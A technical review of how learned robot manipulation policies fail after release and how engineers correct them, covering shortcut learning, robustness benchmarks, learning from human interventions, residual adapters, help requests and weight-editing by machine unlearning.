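# Correcting robot manipulation policies after deployment: repair, staged release and rollback

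## How learned manipulation policies fail after release

A robot manipulation policy is a learned function that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own joints and usually a written instruction into motion commands for an arm and a gripper. Engineers train the policy on recorded examples, and nobody can tell everything the robot will do by inspecting the trained weights, so some faults appear only after release. A correction is any change that engineers then make to stop or replace a behaviour. They may change the weights, add a module or change the surrounding software. The right correction depends on the kind of fault and on how the policy produces motion.

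### From image to motion

A manipulation policy runs in a loop. It receives the latest camera images, often from one camera overlooking the scene and another on the wrist, along with the joint positions and an instruction such as "put the cup in the bin". It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that typically covers about a second of motion or less. A common format uses seven numbers for each action: three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. A low-level controller, a conventional program that runs faster than the policy, converts these numbers into motor commands. The robot carries out part or all of the chunk, takes new images and starts again. Each motion changes the next image, so a small error can move the arm into positions that no training example covered, where the policy's predictions tend to be worse.

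Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a pretrained vision-language model and output robot actions. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) describes OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 real-robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot data sets. Two image encoders turn the picture into features, a small network called the projector maps those features into the input space of the language model Llama 2, and Llama 2 generates action tokens much as a chatbot generates words. Each token stands for a narrow interval in the range of one of the seven numbers that make up an action. The original OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, while a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs chunks of several actions and does not use action tokens.

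The pi-0 family, from the company Physical Intelligence, mostly uses flow matching, though one variant, pi-0-FAST, uses tokens. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε to get τA + (1 − τ)ε, for some τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated motion. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in several small steps to produce a usable chunk. A token policy assigns an explicit probability to every possible action, so an engineer can repair it by directly lowering the probability of an unwanted action, but a flow-matching policy does not output such probabilities.

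Both types usually learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones. Because training scores only this match, the policy can learn to rely on coincidences in the recordings. To adapt a pretrained policy to a new site or task, engineers fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller set of demonstrations. They often leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. In LoRA, a common kind of adapter, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where W is the original weight matrix and B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer entries. Removing BA restores the original policy exactly, which is one reason Ranjan and Polyzou give for making their edits through adapters.

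Much of the research on corrections reports results on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks for a Franka Emika Panda arm. Its four suites are Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and the tasks in Long combine several steps. An evaluation usually runs 50 trials on each of the ten tasks in every suite, for a total of 2,000. Good policies now succeed in more than 95 percent of these trials, so the original LIBERO no longer distinguishes robust policies from fragile ones.

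### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is inability, where the policy lacks the skill. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot that was told to grasp a coffee cup but closed its gripper in the air above it. An automatic judge that read only the program's code and text output accepted the grasp as a success, but a second judge that looked at video frames rejected it.

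A spurious behaviour is an action driven by a cue that correlated with success in training but is irrelevant to the task. Ranjan and Polyzou give the example of a robot that is told "Pick blue cup" and picks up the red one. The robot grasps competently, so more grasping practice would not help.

Unsafe behaviour can injure someone, damage something or violate a stated prohibition, whether or not the task succeeds. For example, a robot might pick up the right cup and set it down in the right place, but injure a person reaching across the table when its forearm strikes their wrist on the way.

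A test that records only success counts the missed grasp and the red cup as equal failures, and the blow to the wrist as a success. It can also count a spurious behaviour as a success when the misleading cue happens to point to the right object. Ranjan and Polyzou report safety violations separately from task success. In their results, two edited versions of OpenVLA had the same violation rate, 5 percent, on data from Open X-Embodiment, but one succeeded at 78 percent of tasks and the other at 40 percent. The second therefore achieved its low violation rate through a general loss of skill.

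### What happens when conditions change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep their high LIBERO scores when test conditions change. They tested ten openly available models, changing one thing at a time: the object layout, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures or the noise in the images. Four of the models had these success rates, in percent:

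| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| pi-0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| pi-0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 |

Only some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were small. They turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, but they also moved it to as much as twice its original distance. The choice of sensors also mattered a lot. When the outside camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 16.8 percent without a wrist camera, compared with 59.7 percent with one.

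Rewording the instructions caused relatively small losses because the words had little influence on what the robot did, as follow-up tests showed. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite and lost heavily only on the Long suite. They then changed the target in the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" while keeping the scene the same. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm still tended to make the movements for the original task. The models seem to have relied heavily on location instead. Several coped well with extra objects on the table, but success dropped sharply when the target object was in a different place.

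These measurements date from 2025, and newer models have since done better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent success across the LIBERO-Plus changes and 98.2 percent on the unchanged tasks. Under altered starting poses, where pi-0 had almost completely failed, it reports 96.2 percent. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent model succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard trials and 8,027 of 10,030 altered ones, without any extra training for the alterations. Performance no longer collapses when tasks are altered, but the two models still fail about one in eight and one in five altered tasks, respectively. A better score also does not show that the shortcuts have gone. A policy unaffected by its instructions will also pass a test that only rewords them, so detecting the problem takes a test like the swapped target.

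### Where spurious cues come from

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace shortcut learning to the way researchers assemble robot data. Open X-Embodiment combines sub-datasets from many laboratories, each with its own camera positions, tables and tasks. The background of an image is therefore enough to identify the laboratory and the tasks that are likely there. In simulation, three policies trained on this data were instructed to "put the spoon on the towel" but picked up a coke can, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset.

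The argument has a simple mathematical core. Let u stand for the factors that bear on the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for those that do not, such as the camera viewpoint. A shortcut becomes possible when u and v are not independent in the training data, because v then carries information about the right action. For a mixture of two equally large sub-datasets that have no value of u or v in common, Xing and colleagues derive the normalised mutual information between the two, a measure that runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (each fixes the other):

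I = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the sum of the entropies of u and v inside the two sub-datasets, in bits, and measures how varied the sub-datasets are. If each has a single task and a single viewpoint, C is 0 and I is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and I drops to a third. More variety within the sub-datasets weakens the correlation, but only tasks or viewpoints shared between them can remove it.

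The researchers then reproduced the effect on a real arm. They fine-tuned pi-0 on two groups of demonstrations, one that paired viewpoint A with one instruction and one that paired viewpoint B with another. When they swapped the pairings, the arm mostly followed the viewpoint, and the success rate was 0.2. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the rate to 0.75, and the arm no longer showed the shortcut. Adding synthetic images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised it from 0.2 to 0.55. The experiment used a single tabletop set-up with very few objects, so these rates are weak evidence of how a policy would perform in a warehouse. It does show that large-scale pretraining did not prevent the shortcut in pi-0, and that fine-tuning on tidy, narrow data can itself create one. Adding more viewpoints is not enough if each task is still seen from only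 one. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints in LIBERO from two to ten but gave every task its own, a smaller VLA's success rate on unfamiliar pairings fell to zero.

### Why tests before release miss these faults

Developers mostly test where they collected their data, with the same cameras in the same places, so the misleading cue and the right action still occur together. If Xing and colleagues had tested their arm only on the original pairs of viewpoint and instruction, they would have had no reason to suspect a problem. After release, a technician may remount the camera or the customer may buy a different table, and the cue may then no longer match the right action.

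Testing each change separately can underestimate the harm when changes occur together. Fei and colleagues applied six kinds of change to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 repeated trials, and found that two changes together reduced performance more than the separate results would predict if their effects were independent. Testing every combination on real hardware is impractical because the number of combinations grows much faster than the budget for trials.

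Testing can also miss a fault because it is rare. If a behaviour occurs once in 500 trials, a test of 100 trials has about an 82 percent chance of missing it. With fifty robots each making 200 attempts a day, it would occur about 20 times a day.

### Where learned policies are in paid service

Robots running learned policies are in paid service in 2026 on a modest scale, and most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Skild AI sells a general robot model that runs on other makers' machines. The company says it has deployed hundreds of robots in more than 60 companies and has revenue at an annual rate of $100 million, according to Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*. It also says its newest model, S1, reaches 96 percent on tasks from its training and 66 percent on others. S1 is due in real-world use by 2027, according to Crow (2026),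 in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*, so current customers have mostly used older software.

Robot.com, formerly the delivery-robot company Kiwibot, has placed nearly 40 of its wheeled R-noid robots with about a dozen customers, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). One robot packs orders at a golf course in New York. Robot.com is developing the robot's model with Physical Intelligence. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), shows a wheel loader filling a dump truck with nobody in the cab, in a commercial deployment in Utah. The company has no revenue yet, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

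Humanoid robots get more attention than these machines but do less paid work. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Yet Agility's total revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, according to *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). The same report cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year and only the low thousands of them work. Such counts usually don't show how much of each robot's motion comes from a learned policy. GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000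 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Use in private homes is further off. Figure, another humanoid maker, reported that its robots completed 56 percent of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, which *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) contrasts with the reliability that housework would need.

Small fleets make rare faults harder to correct, because a vendor with only a few robots at a site will wait a long time to see the same fault twice. Robot.com's figures, for example, work out to three or four robots per customer.

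### Why retraining from scratch is rarely the first response

Fully retraining a policy means training again on something like OpenVLA's 970,000 demonstrations, and if the data contain the shortcut, the new policy may well learn it again. To prevent this, the developer would first have to find the cue the policy relies on and collect examples in which following it leads to the wrong action. Meanwhile, the faulty robot either stands idle or stays in service with its fault. Fine-tuning is much quicker. Physical Intelligence describes a routine shared by its partner companies, which collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to choose which data to collect next. One partner had a working model for deburring small metal parts after four days of this routine.

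New weights can introduce regressions, which are tasks or safety properties on which the new version does worse than the one in service. This can happen even when the new version is better overall. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new model design with its baseline on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. Among tasks with an altered camera, the new model solved 71 that the baseline had failed and failed 9 that the baseline had solved. Each model had only one trial per task, so some of those 9 failures may be due to chance.

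Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in a system that fine-tunes its policy on data recorded during use. On ten simulated tasks, with 50 final trials each, an unchanged policy succeeded 64.8 percent of the time. Fine-tuning every 30 trials and installing each result unchecked raised this only to 65.8 percent. A version that chose when to train, and kept the old policy unless the new one passed a comparison, reached 73.8 percent. Each figure comes from a single learning run per task, and the best version also differed from the unchecked one in when it trained, so the check alone may not account for the gain.

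Engineers and researchers hold five main views on how to correct a policy without starting again. The first is that people should step in when the robot errs, and the policy should learn from their corrections. The second is that engineers should find the weights that produce the unwanted behaviour and edit them to remove it. The third is that the weights should stay as they are, with a layer between the policy and the motors that alters or blocks dangerous commands at run time. The fourth is that the method of repair matters less than releasing the repaired policy in stages, with tests, a few robots before the rest, and a way to return to the old version. The fifth, which comes from machine safety engineering, is that protection against injury should stay in separate functions that do not depend on the policy, and that validation should be repeated after changes.

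## First view: teach the policy from human corrections

Before release, developers have to guess which situations a policy will handle badly. After release, the robot encounters those situations, and a person standing by can take the controls and show the right motion from exactly where the arm has ended up. Each correction supplies an example that the training data lacked. It may also weaken a shortcut the policy has learned. In the two-cup example, an operator who steers the arm from the red cup to the blue one records a case in which the misleading cue doesn't match the right action.

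### Why errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the theory behind this view in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They consider a policy that imitates an expert and errs with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations the expert encounters. The first mistake can take the policy outside its training data, where it may keep making mistakes until the task ends. In a task of T steps, a mistake at any step can spoil up to T later ones, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε. It would be about Tε if each mistake affected only its own step. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, T²ε is 10 mistakes and Tε is 0.1.

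Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on the expert's demonstrations. They run it, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert which action would have been right in each. They add these answers to the data, train a new policy on all the data, and repeat. If the resulting policy errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. After an irreversible mistake, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The theoretical case for teaching is therefore strongest for errors that a person could still put right.

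Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing video game, where a simple controller steered a kart around a track with open edges. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the controller trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well in advance and the data never showed what to do right next to one.

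### From labels to takeovers

People find it hard to look at an image of a robot arm and name the right seven-number action, so later systems let them take over the controls instead. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, an early system of this kind for deployed robots. An operator watches the arm and intervenes when it is about to fail. The recordings are used to train the next version of the policy while the current one keeps working.

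Sirius weights each recorded step by its origin. Interventions get half of the total training weight, so if they make up 5 percent of the recorded steps, each intervention step counts 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 times as much as it would under equal weighting. The 15 robot actions before each takeover get zero weight because the operator took about two seconds to react, and the actions in that interval probably made the takeover necessary. Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks, with 32 final trials per real task. They report that after three rounds, its success rates were 8 percent higher in simulation and 27 percent higher on real hardware than those of earlier methods. The share of steps under human control also fell. But each task had only one operator, who had to watch the robot constantly.

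Later systems have tried to automate the monitoring of robots. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) adds anomaly predictors that learn from operators' past interventions. *ARMADA* (2025) combines automatic failure detection with shared control of several robots. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA started from a higher rate.

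### Fine-tuning on interventions

There are now two technical routes from a set of corrections to a better robot. One continues training the policy itself. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, measured how much the corrections contribute to this. Their robot arm approaches five kinds of component on computer motherboards so that a separate program can remove them. They fine-tuned a policy from the pi-0 family on 710 demonstrations, let it make 70 attempts per component, and had an operator correct the failed attempts from wherever the arm had stopped. They also recorded some clean demonstrations, which start from the normal position and contain no error. They then trained adapters on different parts of this data and tested each in 100 real trials:

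| Further training data | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Corrections only | 0 |
| Clean demonstrations only | 24 |
| Corrections and clean demonstrations, equal weights | 54 |
| The same plus the robot's own usable attempts, equal weights | 64 |
| All three, weighted by progress and origin (PACER) | 87 |

Training on corrections alone removed what little skill the policy had. Corrections begin after an attempt has failed, so they do not show how to approach a component from the start. But they were an important part of the mixture. In a separate test under altered conditions, again with 100 trials per policy, PACER succeeded 72 times with the full mixture, 35 times without the clean demonstrations and 13 times without the corrections. All these trials ended before the arm removed the component, and a trial counted as a success if the operator judged the arm well placed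 to remove it.

Collecting data, training and reinstalling usually happen one after the other. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TIDE, which does all three at the same time. While a two-armed robot works and an operator occasionally takes over, eight data-centre GPUs train its 3-billion-parameter model on the incoming recordings. They produce a new version after every five successful episodes, and the robot switches to it between episodes. During training, the model receives an extra input that labels each action chunk as coming from the human or the policy. In later use, this input is always set to "human".

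The whole session took less than an hour for each of four tasks (inserting a screwdriver bit, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain). Gu and colleagues then ran 20 trials per task without human help. TIDE outperformed both the starting policy and a policy trained on an equal amount of extra demonstrations. But it was only about as good as a version that collected corrections with a fixed policy and trained afterwards. The two tied on the screwdriver bit, and TIDE completed one or two more trials on each of the other tasks. TIDE's advantage is that the policy improves during the session. The experiments did not test whether the robot kept its other skills over a longer period.

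### Leaving the policy frozen and adding a residual

Fine-tuning changes weights that many behaviours share. The other route freezes them and trains a small module whose output is added to the policy's action:

action = base(o) + g(o) · r(o)

Here o is the observation, base(o) is the original policy's action, r(o) is a learned adjustment called the residual, and g(o) is a gate that is 0 or 1. Suppose the robot is lowering a marker into a groove and the policy commands a movement of (4, 0, −2) millimetres, which is 4 forward, 0 sideways and 2 down. The groove lies slightly to one side, and the residual is (0, 1.5, 0). If the gate is open, the arm moves by (4, 0, −2) + 1 · (0, 1.5, 0) = (4, 1.5, −2). If it is closed, the arm still moves by (4, 0, −2). The robot therefore keeps its original behaviour wherever the gate is closed, and removing the module restores that behaviour everywhere. A small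 residual can correct a near miss, but it cannot turn a reach for the wrong cup into a reach for the right one.

*FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea inside a flow-matching policy. An operator holds a button on a virtual-reality controller and nudges the arm while the policy keeps running. An adapter with about 10,000 parameters then learns to adjust the path from random noise to the finished action, so the residual changes the direction of each small step rather than the final command. Suppose the path has four steps and, after two of them, the provisional action is 6 millimetres along some axis, while the corrected action is 10. Half of the path remains, so the adapter's training target is a velocity of (10 − 6) / 0.5 = 8, which covers the missing 4 millimetres in the remaining two steps. A separate small network serves as the gate, which opens when the network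 predicts that a person would have corrected the robot.

Welte and colleagues tried this on a real arm with four tasks: placing a cube, pouring, turning a cup upright and inserting a machine part. For each task they chose four conditions in which the policy nearly always failed, recorded ten corrected attempts in each, and then ran ten test trials in each. FlowCorrect raised the number of successes from 4 to 134 of 160, or 84 percent, although the paper's summary gives 80 percent. Fine-tuning the whole policy on the same data succeeded in 147 of these hard trials. But across 30 ordinary object positions per task, FlowCorrect did better, raising the average success rate from 50 to 65 percent. Full fine-tuning reached 57.5 percent, and FlowCorrect without its gate reached 54 percent. The base policy had learned from only eight demonstrations per task, so the experiment provides little evidence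 about whether FlowCorrect would preserve the skills of a strong policy.

At one hard cube position, the robot succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials because the adapter tended to apply the correction for a nearby position, which needed a nudge in a different direction. When the pouring task used a shorter cup, corrections raised success only from 0 to 2 of 10.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) presents Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), which applies the formula directly to the seven joint angles of a humanoid's right arm. ARC restricts the residual to r = Bz, where B is a matrix with seven rows and two or three columns, and z holds one coefficient per column. The columns are the main directions in which people moved the joints when they corrected the robot. These directions contained 96 to 98 percent of the squared size of the corrections, so the software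 has to learn two or three numbers at each step instead of seven.

The gate learns from the five states recorded before each human correction. When Singh and colleagues instead trained it on states during the corrections, it never opened in ten runs without a person, presumably because the person correcting the robot had already changed what its sensors registered. Finally, the robot practises on its own and chooses the coefficients by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to a reward for success. With eight to ten corrected runs per task, success rose from 12 to 27 of 36 real trials. Out of 12 trials per task, successes rose from 7 to 12 in tray stacking, from 3 to 7 in marker insertion and from 2 to 8 in cup stacking.

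A residual trained to imitate the human corrections succeeded in only 11 of the 36 trials, one fewer than the uncorrected policy. This casts some doubt on the idea that the policy should learn to copy a person's action. A nudge that suits one moment may disturb another object a second later, and imitation does not take that into account. The comparison is not quite fair, since the imitating residual could move all seven joints freely and ARC's residual could not. FlowCorrect did succeed by imitating corrections, perhaps because its hard cases were tested in the same conditions in which the operator had corrected them.

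### When the robot should ask for help

A robot that requests help at the right moments would free the operator from watching it constantly. The usual signal is uncertainty, but a policy can be uncertain for harmless reasons. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an arm that pushes a cube along a shelf in five phases: approach, entry, push, withdrawal and return. The policy has five sub-networks, one per phase, and a router that assigns them weights adding up to 1. The entropy of these weights measures how evenly they are spread, from 0 (one sub-network has all the weight) to 1 (all five have equal weight).

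Suppose the robot is in the first phase and the router gives 0.475 each to the first and second phases and splits the rest evenly. The entropy is 0.567, and the robot is probably just moving on to the next phase. If it gives 0.475 each to the first and fifth phases, the entropy is again 0.567, but the router is now torn between approaching the cube and going home. MoE-DAgger therefore ignores high entropy during a move to the next phase. It requests help in three cases:

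- High entropy persists for a quarter of a second outside such a move.
- The move takes longer than 1.5 seconds.
- The router repeatedly favours an earlier phase.

The robot then stops and holds its position until the operator takes over.

The researchers used several such rules to collect corrections, allowed each about two minutes of human control per task, and tested the retrained policies in 50 real trials on each of two shelves:

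| What triggered a correction | Success, lower / upper shelf (%) | Collisions, lower / upper shelf (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 62 / 52 | 14 / 16 |
| The operator's own judgement | 72 / 68 | 0 / 4 |
| Disagreement between successive action chunks | 82 / 72 | 0 / 0 |
| MoE-DAgger | 84 / 78 | 0 / 0 |

Phase labels clearly improved the entropy signal. With them, its lead over the rule in the third row, which needs no phase labels, is small enough to be chance. Both rules can also miss errors the policy makes confidently. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that a router may settle firmly on one sub-network while the predicted actions are unreliable. A robot that has learned a shortcut may show no uncertainty as it picks up the red cup.

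### Correcting before the error

Operators usually intervene after they see something going wrong, so the corrections they record start with a recovery. A policy trained on many of these may learn to make a mistake and then recover, or to perform recovery movements when nothing is wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PHIL, which uses a headset to show the operator the gripper's planned path in the room. The path covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half-second. If it looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot follows it.

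During the takeover, the policy keeps making predictions, which the headset displays and the software records as rejected. Each rejected chunk A⁻ forms a pair with the actions A⁺ that the robot actually carried out from the same moment. Training then minimises

−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

where ℓ is the policy's ordinary imitation error on a chunk, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the two are compared. The loss falls as the corrected motion becomes a better fit to the policy than the rejected one. An ordinary imitation loss on the original demonstrations runs alongside it.

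The comparison method was HG-DAgger, in which the operator intervenes without a preview and the policy imitates the corrections. Averaged over the tasks and several amounts of training data, PHIL raised success from 44.0 to 70.3 percent for one type of policy and from 57.8 to 76.9 percent for a pretrained VLA. Each condition had five correction episodes and 25 test trials. To separate the effect of the preview from that of the new loss, Jiang and colleagues tested the combinations on the first type of policy, with these success rates in percent:

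| Task | Imitation, no preview | Imitation, preview | Pairs, no preview | Pairs, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56 | 56 | 48 | 56 |
| Fold a towel | 48 | 40 | 36 | 68 |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24 | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20 | 36 | 16 | 40 |

Early correction had no consistent effect on success when the policy only imitated the corrections, and most of the gain came from combining it with training on pairs. Early correction did reduce unnecessary recovery movements about tenfold, counting only successful trials. Rescues were still useful for imitation, which worked best on a mixture of early and late corrections, with success rates of 36 to 60 percent. Success fell to between 0 and 20 percent when the policy was trained on pairs from the same mixture.

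The preview also covers only 1.5 seconds, less than the two seconds the Sirius operator needed to react, so it may not always leave enough time to prevent a fast error. It shows the future path of the gripper's two tips but not of the forearm, which could still hit someone's wrist.

### The cost of attention and the measurement of harm

Reported human effort is often low because it includes only the time at the controls. In TIDE's screwdriver task, the operator controlled the robot for about 48 seconds out of almost 22 minutes of recorded motion, but had to supervise all of it, confirm each success and be ready to step in. Heo and colleagues likewise exclude the time spent watching and labelling phases from their two-minute figure. This work grows with the size of the fleet. In the earlier example of fifty robots, someone or something would have to pick out the 20 faulty attempts among each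 day's 10,000. Zhang and colleagues' Robo-COP, which learns from its own trials, avoids some of this work.

Most of these experiments do not measure harm. The main results for FlowCorrect, ARC and PHIL are success rates. TIDE ends a trial at a safety stop but reports only progress and completion. Heo and colleagues count collisions separately and found none in 50 trials. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 7 percent, and their robot was pushing a cube in a fixed frame with nobody in its way. PACER checks for harm before any real trial by running each candidate policy on recorded images and rejecting it if too many of its predicted motions are unsafe or head for the wrong component. If every candidate fails, the old policy stays in use.

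The selection of training data can even preserve a harmful habit. TIDE learns only from episodes that the operator confirms as successful, and it trains on both the policy's and the human's actions in them. If the arm knocks over a cup but still folds the towel neatly, that rule alone would not exclude the episode. PHIL's rejected predictions give the policy examples of what to avoid, but the loss only makes them less likely than the corrected motions in the recorded situations and does not rule them out elsewhere.

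## Second view: remove the behaviour from the weights

Learning from corrections gives a policy new examples but does not remove the old behaviour. ARC and FlowCorrect leave the original weights unchanged, so the fault can return whenever the gate stays closed. Supporters of weight editing argue that engineers should remove a recurring fault once, in the policy itself. Every robot that runs the policy then gets the repair, without needing an operator or an extra module to suppress the fault.

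*Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that learned handovers from varied demonstrations and passes a knife sometimes handle first and sometimes blade first. Both ways complete the task, but passing it blade first is unsafe. Retraining without the blade-first demonstrations would fix this, but it requires a full training run and the original data. Steering the policy at run time could also work, but one such method, DynaGuide, took 8.47 times as long as the original policy to produce actions in a simulated task. The edited policy ran at its original speed.

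### Forgetting and retaining

Machine unlearning grew out of demands to delete private or copyrighted material from trained models. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, describe its aim: the edited model should behave as if it had never seen a chosen forget set, while keeping its performance on a retain set. A common approach is to minimise

L_retain − λ · L_forget

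where each L is the model's prediction error on one of the sets and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign means that training raises the error on the forget set. Engineers call this gradient ascent, because ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error.

For a token policy, the error on an unwanted action is −log p, where p is the probability the policy gives to that action. The error is about 0.1 when p is 90 percent, 4.6 when p is 1 percent and 9.2 when p is 0.01 percent. Since it has no upper limit, training can keep raising it long after the robot has stopped choosing the action, and each update changes weights that other behaviours share. For example, the robot uses the same finger movement to grasp a red cup and a blue one, so training it not to grasp the red cup can also affect how it grasps the blue one.

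A further difficulty for robots is that an arm in motion needs a next command, and gradient ascent does not supply one. A chatbot that has forgotten a fact can say that it doesn't know.

### How VLA-Forget chooses what to change

Ranjan and Polyzou's method, VLA-Forget, uses three sets of examples. In the two-cup case, the forget set would hold recordings in which the instruction is "Pick blue cup" and the arm reaches for the red one. The retain set holds ordinary tasks. The boundary set holds examples that resemble the forgotten ones but on which the robot's behaviour must not change, such as the same table with the instruction "Pick red cup", where the same grasp is correct. The software finds these boundary examples by searching for retained examples with similar images or wording.

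The next step is to choose which layers to edit. For each layer, the software computes two gradients, g_f and g_r, which are the directions in which the layer's weights would move to raise the error on the forget set and the retain set. Layers in the image encoders and the projector get the score

(‖g_f‖ / ‖θ‖) · (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))

where θ stands for the layer's weights and the cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose ‖g_f‖ / ‖θ‖ is 0.02 in two layers. If the cosine in one is 0.9, forgetting there would also damage retained skills, and the score is only 0.002. If the cosine in the other is 0, the score is 0.02, and VLA-Forget prefers that layer. Language layers get a simpler score, ‖g_f‖ / ‖g_r‖. With the settings that Ranjan and Polyzou list, the method edits two vision layers, two projector layers and three or four language layers.

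It then trains those layers to minimise

L_retain + λ₁ · L_feat − λ₂ · L_forget − λ₃ · L_mismatch

- L_retain is the error in predicting the right action tokens on the retain set, plus a penalty for moving the action probabilities away from those of the original policy.
- L_feat measures how far the internal features of the image encoders and projector have moved on the retain and boundary sets.
- L_forget is the prediction error on the forget set, which training increases.
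- L_mismatch measures how much the action probabilities on the forget set differ from the original ones. Training increases this too, so that the policy does not settle close to its old response.

These terms often pull the weights in opposing directions. A procedure called PCGrad compares their gradients and, where two conflict, removes the conflicting part.

Training runs in three stages. It first edits the vision layers to weaken the visual trigger, then the projector to break the false link between image and instruction, and finally the language layers to make the unwanted action less likely. The software repeatedly checks forgetting and retention, stops when both are good enough, and adds another language layer when forgetting falls short.

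All the changes are in removable LoRA adapters. If engineers merge these into the weights, they need a saved copy of the original weights to undo the edit.

### What VLA-Forget achieved

Ranjan and Polyzou compared VLA-Forget with four existing methods. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, SalUn updates only those weights, and NPO is a gentler relative of gradient ascent. On data from Open X-Embodiment, the results in percent were:

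| Method | OpenVLA: task success | OpenVLA: safety violations | pi-0-FAST: task success | pi-0-FAST: safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 68 | 17 | 65 | 18 |
| SalUn | 71 | 12 | 68 | 13 |
| Gradient ascent | 40 | 5 | 38 | 6 |
| NPO | 74 | 8 | 72 | 9 |
| VLA-Forget | 78 | 5 | 75 | 6 |

VLA-Forget beat gradient ascent in task success by even more on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. OpenVLA succeeded 69 percent of the time after VLA-Forget and 22 percent after gradient ascent. VLA-Forget's lead over NPO was much smaller, at three or four percentage points of success on Open X-Embodiment, and the figures typically varied by one to three points between training runs.

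The tables rank the methods but omit the unedited policy's success rate and the number of trials, so they do not show how much VLA-Forget improved on the original policy. On the behaviours that OpenVLA was supposed to keep, VLA-Forget lowered action accuracy by 21 percentage points compared with the unedited policy. This was the smallest loss among the five methods, but it is still substantial.

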